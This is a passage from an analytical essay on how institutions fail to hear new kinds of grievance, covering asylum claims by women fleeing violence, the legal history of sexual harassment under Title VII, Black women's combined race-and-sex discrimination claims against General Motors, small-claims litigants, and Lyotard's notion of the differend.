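She had also proposed a narrower group, "Salvadoran women viewed as property". The Board replied that she had not shown that "viewed as property" had a commonly accepted meaning in El Salvador, or that Salvadoran society saw such women as a distinct group. This requirement is particularly hard to meet with a new moral concept. She was trying to name a wrong, and the Board wanted evidence that the society where it occurred already recognised its victims as a group. There may be little such evidence where people regard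 the treatment as normal.

Other attempts to narrow the group have met different objections. In May 2026, the Board of Immigration Appeals rejected the group "married Mexican women who are unable to leave their relationship" as circular and insufficiently particular in *Matter of V-A-B-* (2026). In 2014 it had accepted almost the same wording for Guatemalan women. The Convention's wording stayed the same while Attorneys General rejected that precedent in 2018, restored it in 2021 and rejected it again in September 2025, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Matter of S-S-F-M-* (2025). The Second Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, noted that immigration officials must disregard the 2014 ruling under the last of these orders.

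In November 2026, the Board of Immigration Appeals overturned a grant of asylum to a Guatemalan woman whom men had repeatedly grabbed and harassed (*Matter of A-C-V-M-*). She had no lawyer and did not respond to the government's appeal. The Board held that the group "Guatemalan women without partners" lacked clear boundaries, since a "partner" might be anyone from a casual date to a husband. The original judge had also cited political opinion as a ground, reasoning that the men might have seen the woman's walks to school as defiance of male-dominated customs. The Board found no evidence that they had, and added that an opinion about social customs is not a political opinion unless it has something to do with the government.

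Some narrower groups have succeeded. Federal courts have sided with Cameroonian widows and with young women of a minority religion who lived alone in Albania. Besides being women, they could point to something about themselves that was fairly easy to check. A woman who is in danger simply because she is a woman may have no such fact.

The Board also said that its 2025 ruling did not affect claims based on female genital mutilation. One appeals court had earlier accepted "Somali females" as a group because 98 percent of women in Somalia had undergone it. In *The Exception that Disproves the Rule*, Isaacson (2025) argues that this exception shows that the ruling is incoherent. Clanchy adopts the philosopher Ezgi Sertler's earlier explanation of why genital mutilation and domestic violence are treated differently. Sertler's explanation is that genital mutilation is relatively uncommon in the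 United States, so American judges can condemn it and feel that their country is morally superior, whereas domestic violence is common there and calling it persecution would be less comfortable. Clanchy therefore counts the refusal of many domestic-violence claims as contributory injustice.

Sertler's explanation is plausible, but it concerns motives that the judges do not state. The Board's stated reason was that only Congress can add a ground. That position resembles the one the English exam boards were in in 2020, when they heard appeals but had no power over the grading model, except that the Board had some choice about how to read the open-ended ground. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the size of a group such as "all women in Guatemala" did not disqualify it. Several other appeals courts have held that sex alone is not enough, and the Board followed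 them. Everyone on the Board already had the concepts of a woman and of violence against women. The applicant needed different judges or a different law, and new vocabulary would not have helped her much.

The Board of Immigration Appeals has been narrowing the ground for other applicants too. In May, it rejected the proposed group "Mexican men with Schizoaffective Disorder" in *Matter of L-A-D-* (2026). Appeals courts sometimes object. In June, the Fourth Circuit ruled that the Board had failed to examine the group proposed by a Salvadoran woman who had fled family violence (Setty, 2026, *4th Circ. Partially Revives Salvadoran's Immigration Case*). In July, the Ninth Circuit revived a claim based on an age-defined group (Varona, 2026, *9th Circ. Says Age-Based Groups Are Immutable In Asylum Bid*). An open-ended ground can cover wrongs that its drafters did not foresee, but how much it covers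 depends on who interprets it.

### Helping people explain, or no longer asking them to

Most proposals for preventing these injustices accept that applicants must explain themselves and try to make explaining easier. Campaigners coin and spread new concepts, courts teach jurors about common myths, and officials learn to listen better. Clanchy calls this neutralising the harmful effects of gatekeeping. The alternative is to "transcend" gatekeeping, so that people no longer need to explain themselves to the gatekeeper.

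An institution can stop requiring people to prove that they qualify, for instance by replacing some benefits with a sufficiently generous basic income, opening the borders, or letting informed patients decide on their own treatment. People can also get help outside the institution. A mutual aid group may support someone through a bad month, and some trans patients get hormones without a prescription or raise money for surgery elsewhere.

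Clanchy sees one great advantage in this approach: it works even when officials refuse to understand. A stubborn official can resist any amount of explanation, but his misunderstanding can't harm a claimant who doesn't need his approval. Dismantling a gate, however, requires the cooperation of people in power, who may be just as unwilling to give it, and Clanchy concedes that no national leader is likely to open the borders soon. Going round the gate avoids this problem, though it may depend on neighbours with money to spare.

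Removing the requirement to explain one's circumstances suits goods that an institution can give to everyone. A government can pay every resident an income without asking about their lives, but it can't give everyone legal redress for sexual harassment. Clanchy therefore accepts that victims will always have to explain to some authority what happened to them.

When someone complains that the objective itself leaves something out, it seems even harder to excuse them from explaining. They want the institution to value something new, and nobody can arrange that without finding out what it is. The change would also apply to everyone, since residents can't each have their own version of the state's objective in the way they can each receive an unconditional income. They can't easily work around the objective either, because a mutual aid group can replace a lost benefit but not a government's aims.

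Institutions could still require less explanation from people who object. Voters can dismiss a government without giving a reason, and a state could suspend a policy once enough people had objected, whether or not they could say why. When the British government gave every student the higher of two grades in August 2020, no student had to prove that the model was unfair. Measures like these can stop an institution from doing something, but someone would still have to explain what it should value instead.

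Unconditional provision would also make being misunderstood less harmful. A woman with a secure income could leave a job where she was suffering a wrong that nobody had named, without having to justify her decision to a benefits office. But the people in charge of the objective might then see only that she had resigned, and not learn why.

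## How sexual harassment became a claim that courts would hear

Carmita Wood, the woman in Fricker's best-known example, resigned from Cornell University in June 1974. She was 44, had four children, and worked as an administrative assistant to a professor. The stress of fending off his sexual advances had made her physically ill. Cornell turned down her request for a transfer, and New York State then refused her unemployment benefit. In 1986, the US Supreme Court recognised sexual harassment at work as illegal discrimination. Few new moral concepts have such a well-documented path into a formal channel.

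In autumn 1974, Lin Farley, a former Associated Press reporter, taught a course at Cornell on women and work. There was little to read on the subject, so she and her students talked about their own jobs. According to Baker (2005), in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, Farley soon realised that every woman in the room had quit or lost a job at least once because of men's behaviour. Then Wood came to Farley's office for help. Farley's colleague Karen Sauvigné later recalled that the staff, the students and Wood had all had such an experience and had never told anyone.

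Farley, Sauvigné and their colleague Susan Meyer helped Wood to appeal. They also founded an organisation, Working Women United, and planned a "speak-out", a meeting at which women would describe what had happened to them. To publicise it, they needed a name for the subject. Erin Blakemore recounts for History.com that they considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment". Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné put the phrase into print in a press release dated 3 April 1975, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*.

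The phrase "sexual harassment" was about a month old on 4 May, when 275 women came to a community centre in Ithaca and about twenty of them spoke. The organisers kept reporters out and asked the audience not to challenge anyone's story. In the transcript, Working Women United Institute's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), a factory worker says that when someone handed out leaflets for the event at her plant, the men spent the day yelling "That's sexual harassment!" at one another and laughing.

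No statistics existed, so the organisers handed out questionnaires. Enid Nemy reported the results that August in the New York Times article *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*. Of 185 respondents, more than 70 percent had experienced some form of harassment, and more than half of those who had complained through official channels said that nothing was done. The respondents were women at the speak-out and members of a public employees' association in a nearby city, so the figures can't show how common harassment was elsewhere. They do suggest that many women had complained about harassment before it had a name.

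Wood lost her appeal.

### Who lacked the concept

Fricker took Wood's story from *In Our Time* (1999), a memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller. In Brownmiller's telling, a claims investigator asked Wood why she had left her job after eight years. Wood was ashamed and could not describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the office refused her claim.

Farley and colleagues gave a different account in their press release. They wrote that the state service had called Wood's reasons "personal" and "non-compelling", and had ruled that neither the harassment nor the illness it caused was good cause to leave a job. If so, officials knew at least roughly what had happened and chose the word "personal" themselves.

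If Wood could not explain herself, she suffered hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's original sense, and she needed other women to compare experiences with, which Farley's class provided. But if she told the office about the professor and it filed her account under "personal", the office lacked the category, and a new word would have helped her only if officials had agreed to use it.

The surviving accounts do not settle the matter. Farley and her colleagues were campaigning to overturn the ruling, and they described it using a phrase they had just chosen. They did not quote Wood's form, so the office may have been repeating her own word. Brownmiller was writing more than twenty years later. Both accounts could be true if Wood said "personal" at a first interview and gave details afterwards.

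Wood's appeal is more informative, because by April 1975 she had a name for what had happened and an organisation behind her. She told the press that pinching, leering and "immoral proposals" were as intolerable at work as poor lighting or insufficient ventilation, conditions that people already accepted as grounds for complaint. She still lost, and her own lack of a word can hardly explain that. Her situation now resembled the cases in Goetze's *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (2018), where a group has a concept that outsiders lack. It is unclear whether the officials who heard the appeal failed to grasp the concept, or understood it but did not think it justified resigning.

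Other women at the speak-out had met both kinds of obstacle. Kate Harps, a secretary at Cornell, had stopped dating her boss, who then began to find fault with everything she did. She complained to his superior and to the university's ombudsman, and a friend raised the matter with the director of personnel. The director asked whether her boss was touching her, and he was not. Harps had described her problem clearly, but in her view the director had no interest in the abuse of power she was complaining about.

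Yet Harps also said she had believed for years that the problem was her own inability to cope. Connie Korbel, a friend of Wood's, said she realised only while listening to Farley's opening speech that she could not remember a job without sexual harassment. These women could describe each incident, but they had lacked a reason to connect the incidents or to see them as anything other than bad luck or their own fault.

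Some silences came from fear or threats, not from a missing concept. Wood recalled that when she was sixteen and working as a waitress, her boss took her downstairs on the pretext of showing her the wine cellar. She never told her parents, because she needed the job and thought her father would have killed the man. A mailroom clerk named Lou did report her boss for groping her, and the personnel officer seems to have understood her complaint well. He told her that it was very serious, and a week later he warned her that she would face a libel suit if she spoke about it.

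Not every benefits office needed the new term. In October 1973, Adrienne Tomkins, a secretary at a New Jersey electricity company, went to lunch with her supervisor to discuss a promotion. He told her that they would have to have sex to work together, and he kept her in the bar by force. *Plaintiff-Appellant's Appeal Brief, Tomkins v. Public Service Electric and Gas Company*, by her lawyer Nadine Taub (1977), states that Tomkins contacted the state unemployment agency the next morning and learned that she could claim benefits if she left her job. New Jersey had its own rules, and Tomkins was alleging a physical assault that anyone would have recognised as wrong. Still, her experience is a reason not to assume that Wood's claim failed simply because the term did not yet exist.

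### Turning harassment into discrimination

Tomkins stayed at the company until it fired her in January 1975. She sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against anyone in the "terms, conditions or privileges of employment" because of race, sex or certain other characteristics. Title VII does not mention sexual advances, so a woman who wanted to use it had to show that her boss had treated her as he did because of her sex, and that this had changed the terms of her job.

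Women had begun making this argument before the Ithaca group chose its name. Between August 1974 and November 1976, federal district courts issued written opinions in six such cases and ruled against the woman in five. Baker reports that employers dismissed the behaviour as "bad manners", while judges called it a personal and isolated problem unrelated to gender or employment. Wood's benefit claim had also failed because the matter was considered "personal".

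Herbert Stern, the judge in Tomkins's case, called the abuse of authority by supervisors an "unhappy and recurrent feature of our social experience", but held that it was not sex discrimination, even when its purpose was sexual. Taub attributes his ruling largely to a fear that such claims would swamp the federal courts. Stern did let Tomkins go to trial over how the company had treated her after she complained, so it could be liable for that treatment but not for what her supervisor had done.

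Diane Williams's case was the exception among the six. Williams was a public information specialist at the US Justice Department. She said that her supervisor, Harvey Brinson, began to reprimand and humiliate her after she refused his advances. He dismissed her in September 1972. An examiner in the department's own complaint procedure rejected her complaint in 1973. A court sent it back, and in February 1975 a second examiner found that Brinson had made advances, that Williams had rejected them, and that the faults Brinson then found in her work were not serious. The examiner recommended that the department reinstate her with back pay, but the official with the final say overruled him on the ground that her dismissal was not sex discrimination as the department's regulations defined it.

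Back in court, the government's lawyers defended that result with an argument that Judge Charles Richey (1976), in *Williams v. Saxbe*, called "cogent and almost persuasive". They argued that finding discrimination requires identifying the class of people treated worse, then asking what distinguishes them from everyone else. If an employer refuses to hire women, the difference is gender. Brinson had punished Williams for refusing to have sex with him, so they said the class was people who refuse, which could include men.

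Richey answered that Brinson had put "an artificial barrier to employment" before one gender and not the other. He relied on two earlier cases, one about a company that refused to hire women with pre-school children but hired men who had them, and the other about an airline that required its stewardesses to be single. Men can also have small children and marry, so neither rule depended on a characteristic found only in women. Courts had treated both as sex discrimination because the employers applied them only to women. Richey thought the same reasoning applied to a demand for sex. His opinion of 20 April 1976 was the first reported decision in favour of a woman who made this kind of claim under Title VII.

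Under this argument, a woman who harassed only her male staff would be discriminating, and so would a gay man who harassed only men. Richey accepted in a footnote the odd consequence that a bisexual supervisor who made the same demands of men and women would not be discriminating, because nobody would be worse off on account of their sex.

### What Black plaintiffs contributed

Three of the six women who brought these cases, Williams, Paulette Barnes and Margaret Miller, were African American. Baker argues that their knowledge of race discrimination helped them to see a boss's advances as discrimination. Barnes and Williams worked for government agencies that dealt with race discrimination, and Barnes and Miller originally filed complaints of race as well as sex discrimination. They also knew that courts had applied Title VII to racial harassment. A lawyer could therefore ask a judge to extend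 an accepted idea from race to sex, both of which Title VII lists, and this was a smaller request than asking him to recognise a new wrong.

Taub's precedents for Tomkins included *Rogers v. EEOC* (1971), in which an appeals court held that an employer could break the law by creating a working environment heavily charged with ethnic or racial discrimination. This idea mattered more as the law developed, because many women were never explicitly offered a promotion in exchange for sex but worked among men who made the job unbearable.

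The appeals courts began to side with the women in 1977. In February, according to Taub's brief, the Fourth Circuit allowed one of the six cases to proceed. In July, the appeals court in Washington ruled for Barnes in a detailed opinion that more than seventy courts have since cited. Its author, Spottswood Robinson, was a Black judge who had been a leader in the civil rights movement. In November, the appeals court in Philadelphia reversed Judge Stern's decision against Tomkins.

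### The order of events

Setting out the lawsuits beside the campaign shows that they started separately.

| Date | In courts and government agencies | In the movement and the press |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Williams files a complaint of sex discrimination | |
| 1974 | A district court rejects Barnes's claim | Farley's class compares experiences |
| March to May 1975 | A district court in Arizona rejects another claim; Farley testifies to New York City's Commission on Human Rights | The Ithaca group names sexual harassment and holds its speak-out |
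| August 1975 | | The New York Times covers the issue |
| 1976 | Williams wins; three other women lose in district courts | Activists found the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion in Massachusetts |
| February to November 1977 | Appeals courts accept the claim | *Ms.* magazine puts harassment on its cover |
| 1979 to 1980 | Congress holds hearings; the federal employment commission issues guidelines | MacKinnon publishes *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* |
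| 1986 | The Supreme Court decides *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* | |

Williams and Barnes could hardly have got their argument from the Ithaca group, since both had begun their cases before the group formed. The influence may have run partly the other way. At the speak-out, Wood described women in Arizona who were suing a firm over their boss's behaviour, and Meyer said it looked as though Title VII covered the problem and that they needed "a specific ruling". Sauvigné had made the same argument about Title VII in a letter in March. The organisers were trying to bring the problem under existing law within weeks of choosing a name.

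By 1977 the movement's work was reaching judges directly. Taub supported her argument with two surveys of harassed women, one by *Redbook* magazine and one by the Working Women's Institute, the successor to the Ithaca group. Two public interest organisations and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, filed briefs supporting Tomkins. Taub also packed the courtroom with students to show the judges how much the issue mattered to women.

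Baker concludes that activism contributed to the reversals on appeal. That seems likely for Tomkins but is harder to show for Barnes, who won in July, before the burst of television and magazine coverage that autumn. Richey had also reached his decision by reasoning from ordinary employment cases, and other judges might have followed him even without a campaign.

Officials who were gathering evidence rather than deciding claims took up the concept faster. Farley testified to New York City's human rights commission in April 1975, and its head, Eleanor Holmes Norton, said she wanted the issue written into the city's affirmative action programmes. *Issue Draws National Support*, in Working Women United's newsletter, reported that Norton was already changing her guidelines as a result. Norton could listen to an account of harassment without first being persuaded that it fitted a statute. She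 later chaired the EEOC, which issued national guidelines in 1980, though Baker dates their final adoption to 1981.

The guidelines covered two kinds of harassment. In "quid pro quo" harassment, a supervisor demands sex in return for a job or promotion. In "hostile environment" harassment, supervisors or colleagues make the workplace intimidating or offensive, whether or not they demand anything. Women in mining and construction had pressed for the broader definition. In one Kentucky case, male colleagues had stripped a coal miner, Frieda Myers, and covered her in grease. Her employer agreed to pay her $2,000. In 1986, in a case brought by Mechelle Vinson, another Black woman, the Supreme Court ruled that both kinds violate Title VII.

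### What the courts' version left out

The activists never fully agreed on what sexual harassment was. Working Women United sought a remedy mainly through the law. Three former rape crisis workers founded the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion in June 1976. The Alliance doubted that American courts could deal with the problem, and it ran a telephone hotline and offered counselling.

They also disagreed about causes. In *Sexual Shakedown* (1978), the first book on the subject, Farley argued that men harassed women at work to keep control of female labour. Freada Klein, one of the Alliance's founders, objected in a review that Farley had ignored class and race. Farley replied that it was absurd to suppose the idea had originated with capitalism. Lynn Wehrli, another founder, had argued in her 1976 master's thesis that harassment both expressed and maintained the inequalities between men and women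 and between employers and employees.

Title VII covered only one of these. It applied when a boss used his power over a woman because she was a woman, but it did not address the power that bosses have over everyone who works for them. Judge Stern recognized that second power when he deplored supervisors' abuse of authority, but he found nothing in the statute to cover it. Richey's bisexual supervisor would escape liability for the same reason, though the Alliance would have considered his abuse of his employees just as bad.

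Race dropped out of some cases even though Title VII lists it, because a complaint that began as both race and sex discrimination could succeed as sex discrimination alone. In 1976, the Organization of Black Activist Women had told the court hearing Williams's case that Black women were especially vulnerable to harassment. Race also faded from a case brought under a related education law. Pamela Price, a Black student at Yale, alleged that a white professor had offered her an A in return for sex and gave her a C when she refused. She lost at trial. A lawyer on the case told Baker that the students discussed race constantly, yet it hardly appears in the reported decisions.

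Many of the women in Ithaca had used the term "sexual harassment" more broadly than any court did. Susan Madar told the speak-out that employers had passed her over, or sent her home, because they did not find her attractive enough, which she counted as sexual harassment. Mary Shelley, a secretary at Cornell, applied the term to her fear that she could never make a career there as a lesbian. Early on, Working Women United defined harassment as the treatment of women workers as sexual objects. A court would have struggled to apply a definition that broad because it didn't specify what an employer must stop doing, so an enforceable rule probably had to be narrower.

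Wisconsin passed the first state law against sexual harassment in 1978, but the law was too narrow. It covered only employers who made benefits depend on "sexual contact or sexual intercourse", so it would have allowed the shouting and leering that one speaker had described on a factory floor in 1975. By 1986, the Supreme Court had accepted a concept that could cover her case, so the legal definition then included part of what the early rulings had left out.

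The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon did the most to put the movement's theory into the language of discrimination law. Sauvigné had written to women lawyers in 1975 to ask if they had any harassment cases, and MacKinnon was one of the few who answered. Her 1979 book treats harassment as a form of male dominance, much as Wehrli's thesis had, but develops this into a detailed legal argument. She later helped write Vinson's brief to the Supreme Court. Many people now credit her with inventing the claim, perhaps because she wrote in a form that lawyers could cite. Baker thinks this credit is unfair to the plaintiffs and organisers who came before her.

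These rulings did not bind the kind of office that had turned Wood away. In 1995, a New York woman resigned over her supervisor's alleged sexual harassment and claimed unemployment benefit. Everyone involved had known the term "sexual harassment" for years, but according to *In re the Claim of Victoria K. Braband*, officials at first disqualified her for leaving voluntarily without good cause, and a judge upheld their decision after a hearing. The state's appeal board awarded her the benefit that October, and her former employer challenged the award in court.

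## What changes when a grievance is put into official terms

Women who sued over sexual harassment had to present it as sex discrimination before a court would hear them. This is an example of translation, which here means restating a grievance in official terms so that a formal channel will accept it. Most people who use a formal channel do some translating, often with help from a lawyer, a union official or a friend who knows the forms. Translation can win remedies that the complainant's own words would not. But officials may then answer the translated complaint without addressing the original.

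### Naming, blaming and claiming

A grievance has usually changed several times before any official sees it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps: naming, blaming and claiming. One of its examples is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of this work. Naming happened when they came to see their breathlessness as an injury. A man who then held his employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible was blaming, and he had a grievance. When he asked the company for a remedy, he was claiming. If the company refused, offered less or kept him waiting, he had a dispute.

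Naming in this sense happens in one person's mind and doesn't require a new word, though a new concept can make it much easier. Kate Harps, the Cornell secretary, could describe her boss's behaviour but had blamed herself for years. Psychologists have found that people who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury, or to complain about it if they do.

According to Felstiner and colleagues, only a small fraction of injuries turn into disputes, and most of the rest drop out early. People don't notice that something has harmed them, or they notice and blame nobody, or they tell their families but not the person responsible.

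Those who do speak up often tone the story down. Stevanovic, Leinonen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies of how people talk about being slighted, bullied or discriminated against in *Hermeneutic injustice and troubling experiences of interactional inequality*. Speakers tried to seem credible and restrained, and many tried not to sound like complainers. In one interview, a woman in a mostly male workplace said that people in meetings, especially suppliers, would talk to her colleague John although she made the decisions. She said this amused her, then added that she didn't come across a lot of sexism. An employer who recorded only her last remark would see no reason to investigate.

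Governments that want to make justice more accessible mostly work on the later steps, such as waiving court costs or setting up small-claims courts. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that this gives a further advantage to people who have already turned their experience into a dispute. If poorer people drop out earlier, cheaper courts could even widen the gap.

Lawyers and courts then change the grievance again. In a hypothetical case used to train mediators, a wife hits her husband's lover with a rock. The police and the court deal with the assault, and the two women discuss the husband only in mediation. The change can also affect what people ask for. Some victims of a defective product may want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, which would make it safer for everyone, but American courts award the victim only money for unintentional harm. A lawyer whose fee comes out of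 that money has a reason to encourage clients to want it.

The three steps are a framework with illustrations, and they are hard to measure. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* points out that the steps are hard to tell apart and that researchers cannot record many of the injuries people never notice. Nobody can therefore say what share of grievances disappears at each step. Felstiner and colleagues also warn against judging a procedure only by asking people about it afterwards. An evaluator who doesn't know the original problem cannot tell how far the outcome departs from it, so an office that files only the translated complaint can never make that comparison.

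### Rules and relationships in small-claims courts

In small-claims courts, people often have to put their grievances into legal terms themselves. William O'Barr, an anthropologist, and John Conley, a lawyer and anthropologist, explain in *Litigant Satisfaction Versus Legal Adequacy in Small Claims Court Narratives* that these courts apply ordinary law but greatly relax the rules of evidence and procedure. People without lawyers can therefore tell their stories more or less as they like. Conley and O'Barr published their main study of these courts, *Rules versus Relationships*, in 1990.

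The researchers Mertz describes in *Language, Law, and Social Meanings* studied 14 judges in six cities. They interviewed 101 plaintiffs before trial, taped the trials in 466 cases and interviewed 29 litigants afterwards. They transcribed the 156 trials with the most dialogue, so the transcripts lean towards cases in which the defendant contested the claim.

Conley and O'Barr distinguished two ways of presenting a case. "Relational" litigants talked about the people involved, their history and what each of them needed or deserved. "Rule-oriented" litigants talked about the facts relevant to a particular legal rule. Cahn (1992), in *Speaking Differences*, quotes an example of each. A woman was suing her neighbour over encroaching weeds and general harassment. When the judge asked how some trees and shrubs came to be removed, she began with the neighbour's return to the house three years earlier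 and who used to look after the hedge. In another case, a litigant seeking payment of a hospital bill gave the date of admission, the total charge, what the insurance had paid and the $940.60 still owing.

Mertz describes a case in which tenants rented a run-down house that they hoped to repair and buy. They later sued for their deposit and $1,000 for the work they had done, claiming that the landlords had misrepresented the state of the house. In court the tenants mostly explained their predicament, including that they'd had only a month to find somewhere to live. The landlords, who won, talked about the inspection done before the tenants moved in, to show that the tenants had known what they were getting.

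Conley and O'Barr thought that rule-oriented talk generally worked better, and that business people, landlords and professionals were the most likely to use it. Most of the judges were rule-oriented too. But the researchers based their finding on interpreting transcripts, and chose not to quantify the material because most litigants mixed the two styles, so the finding does not show how much more often one style won. Landlords and hospitals also go to court more often and probably keep better records, so some may have had stronger cases, and the tenants might have lost whichever style they used.

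There is better evidence that the manner of speaking matters. In earlier experiments by the same team, potential jurors found speakers less credible if they hedged and hesitated, as people in relatively powerless positions tend to do. But those experiments did not test whether talking about rules helps.

The two categories can also be hard to apply. Cahn discusses a man who had co-signed a loan for a woman's furniture, was making most of the payments and sued to get the furniture back. The judge proposed that the woman pay the man what she owed, and both left dissatisfied. She told the researchers afterwards that the furniture had been a gift and that he had gone to court because she turned him down. The judge may have mistaken a failed romance for a debt, or the two may have wanted a settlement that spared them further contact. Another litigant won by default and was furious that she never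 got to tell the story she had prepared.

A grievance does not always need official language to succeed. Cahn cites an interview study by Sarat in which a welfare client got her food stamps restored by appealing to "human decency" instead of claiming a right. This presumably worked because someone at the welfare office had some discretion.

### Black women at General Motors

The small-claims tenants had a legal category that fitted their complaint but captured too little of it. Five Black women who sued General Motors in June 1975 knew the categories well and had lawyers from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a leading civil rights organisation, but they needed two categories at once.

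Hardly anyone disputed the facts that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit set out in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970, the company's St. Louis plant employed only one Black woman, a janitor. It kept women off the assembly line except where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production, and it blamed state laws that limited women's working day. None of the women who made seats and upholstery in the "cushion room" were Black. The plant hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By then, 155 of its roughly 8,500 employees were Black women, less than 2%, in a metropolitan area where Black women made up nearly 22% of the population.

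In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors laid off more than 2,000 workers. Its union agreement required it to lay off the newest workers first, and the cuts reached everyone hired after 24 May 1968. Every Black woman in production lost her job. The five plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule continued the effects of the company's past discrimination, since they could not have built up seniority in jobs that had been closed to them. They sued on behalf of all Black women the company had treated this way.

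In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Harris Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled that the women suing General Motors could sue for race discrimination or for sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He rejected the sex claim, partly because General Motors had hired women before Title VII took effect, so he thought its seniority rule did not perpetuate earlier sex discrimination. He accepted that the race claim was viable but wanted it joined to another race case against the company before a different judge. The women objected that their suit was not purely about race and that joining the cases would defeat its purpose. When the other judge refused to take their claim, Wangelin dismissed the whole action.

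Crenshaw (1989) points out in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* that the women General Motors had hired before Title VII were white. In her analysis, the judge had in effect defined sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men, so Black women were protected only where their experience matched one or the other. She calls this a "single-axis" framework because it considers one kind of disadvantage at a time.

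Whether separate tests for sex and race detect discrimination against Black women depends on how a court applies them. Suppose that 100 white men, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 Black women apply to a firm, which hires half of each group except Black women, of whom it hires none. A judge who asks only whether the firm hires women and whether it hires Black people will find that it does both. A judge who compares rates will find that it hired 50% of the men and 25% of the women, and 50% of the white applicants and 25% of the Black applicants. Both comparisons show the harm, but neither shows that the firm hired no Black women. If only one in ten of the women applicants is Black, the hiring rate for women is 45%, compared with 50% for men, a gap that a court might put down to chance.

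Wangelin refused a combined category because he thought it would create a "super-remedy" beyond what the law's drafters had intended. He also feared that "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination" would produce an endless series of new protected classes. His objection has some merit, since Title VII lists five characteristics, every worker belongs to many combinations of them, and in a large workforce some small group will always have done badly by chance.

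Crenshaw answers that courts already hear combined claims from white men. A white man who alleges "reverse discrimination" usually can't show that his employer disfavours white people or men in general, since it treats white women and Black men well. She found no case in which a court rejected a white man's claim because it combined race and sex.

Stating the combined claim openly could also backfire. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. Because she had complained of discrimination "as a Black female", an appeals court doubted that she could represent white women, and she could not use the figures for all women or for all Black workers. The remaining numbers were so small that, as the court noted, promoting two more Black women to supervisor would have produced the expected share. The court held that she had not made even an initial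 case. Other courts refused to let Black women represent Black men in race cases. Crenshaw acknowledges that she doesn't know the circumstances behind these lawsuits, but her argument is about how the judges reasoned and doesn't depend on whether each woman deserved to win.

On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did "not subscribe entirely" to Wangelin's reasoning, but it upheld his dismissal of the Title VII claims because the Supreme Court had ruled, while the appeal was pending, that an ordinary seniority system remains lawful even if it prolongs the effects of discrimination from before Title VII. The Eighth Circuit sent the race claim back for reconsideration. It was Wangelin who refused to combine race and sex, though Pappoe attributes that refusal to the appeals court. Even judges who fully accepted "Black women" as a category would probably have had to uphold the layoffs.

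Three years later, another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, accepted a combined claim in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), holding that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it discriminates against neither Black men nor white women. The court extended the cases about mothers and stewardesses that Judge Richey had relied on in 1976. Lawyers call this "sex-plus" discrimination because the employer rejects only women with some further characteristic, which in *Jefferies* was race.

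In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a district court in Washington limited the borrowed reasoning to one "plus" because it feared that claims would otherwise multiply without end. The Ninth Circuit took a broader view in *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994), saying that splitting an Asian woman's claim into separate race and sex parts could distort what had happened to her. Crenshaw objects that even the courts that protect Black women tend to treat their claims as a departure from the standard claim.

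People who complain of discrimination at work in the United States now commonly name several grounds. Minna Kotkin attributes the growth in multiple claims partly to the EEOC's intake procedure, which leads people to list their identities before they have much basis for choosing one kind of bias. But ticking the boxes for race, sex and age does not show that the three worked together. Kotkin notes that stereotypes about women have faded somewhat while those about "older African American women" persist, and a woman who faces the latter may find little evidence of stereotyping against women in general.

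### Lyotard's differend

In *The Differend* (1983), the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard distinguished a damage, which a person can prove under rules both sides share, from a wrong, which includes the loss of any means of proving it. He called a conflict a "differend" when a tribunal settles it in one party's language and the wrong done to the other party cannot be expressed in that language. The injured party may then seem to have no case, or a smaller complaint than she really has.

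One of Lyotard's examples is a worker before a labour tribunal. The worker can argue about pay and hours, which are the terms on which he sells his labour. If he thinks his labour should not be bought and sold at all, he cannot argue that there, because he can only make pleas as a seller of it. He may be able to explain his complaint clearly to his friends, but the tribunal cannot act on it.

Wangelin's ruling looks like a differend, because the five women could complain as Black people or as women, but their complaint was true only of Black women. Yet the obstacle lasted only until other judges extended the existing rules. Courts also told the plaintiffs in the early harassment cases that they had no claim, then accepted most of their argument within a few years. If Lyotard's thesis is that tribunals permanently exclude such wrongs, these cases count against it. But he also thought that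 people should look for new ways to express what they cannot yet say, so he can hardly have believed that every exclusion was permanent.

Lyotard could reply that compensation from a court repairs the damage but leaves the wrong unexpressed. This may be true in some cases, but as a general rule it would make his thesis impossible to test, because every successful translation would count as further evidence of what the court had failed to hear. A fairer test is whether official terms can express the part of the complaint that mattered most to the complainants. After *Jefferies*, they could express much of what mattered most to Black women whom an employer had refused to promote. Activists who objected to the power that bosses have over everyone could get very little of their complaint into those terms. Lyotard's argument is most convincing for people like his worker, who can use the official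 language only by conceding the point in dispute.

### Official language as a lever

People with little power often choose official language because it commits officials to something. The political scientists Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li studied this in *Rightful Resistance in Rural China* (2006). In the 1990s, many villagers faced heavy local fees, rigged village elections and corrupt cadres. Some obtained the central government's laws and policies, read them to local officials and demanded that they comply. One policy capped certain local levies at 5% of villagers' average income in the previous year. If township officials ignored them, the villagers took the text to higher authorities or to journalists.

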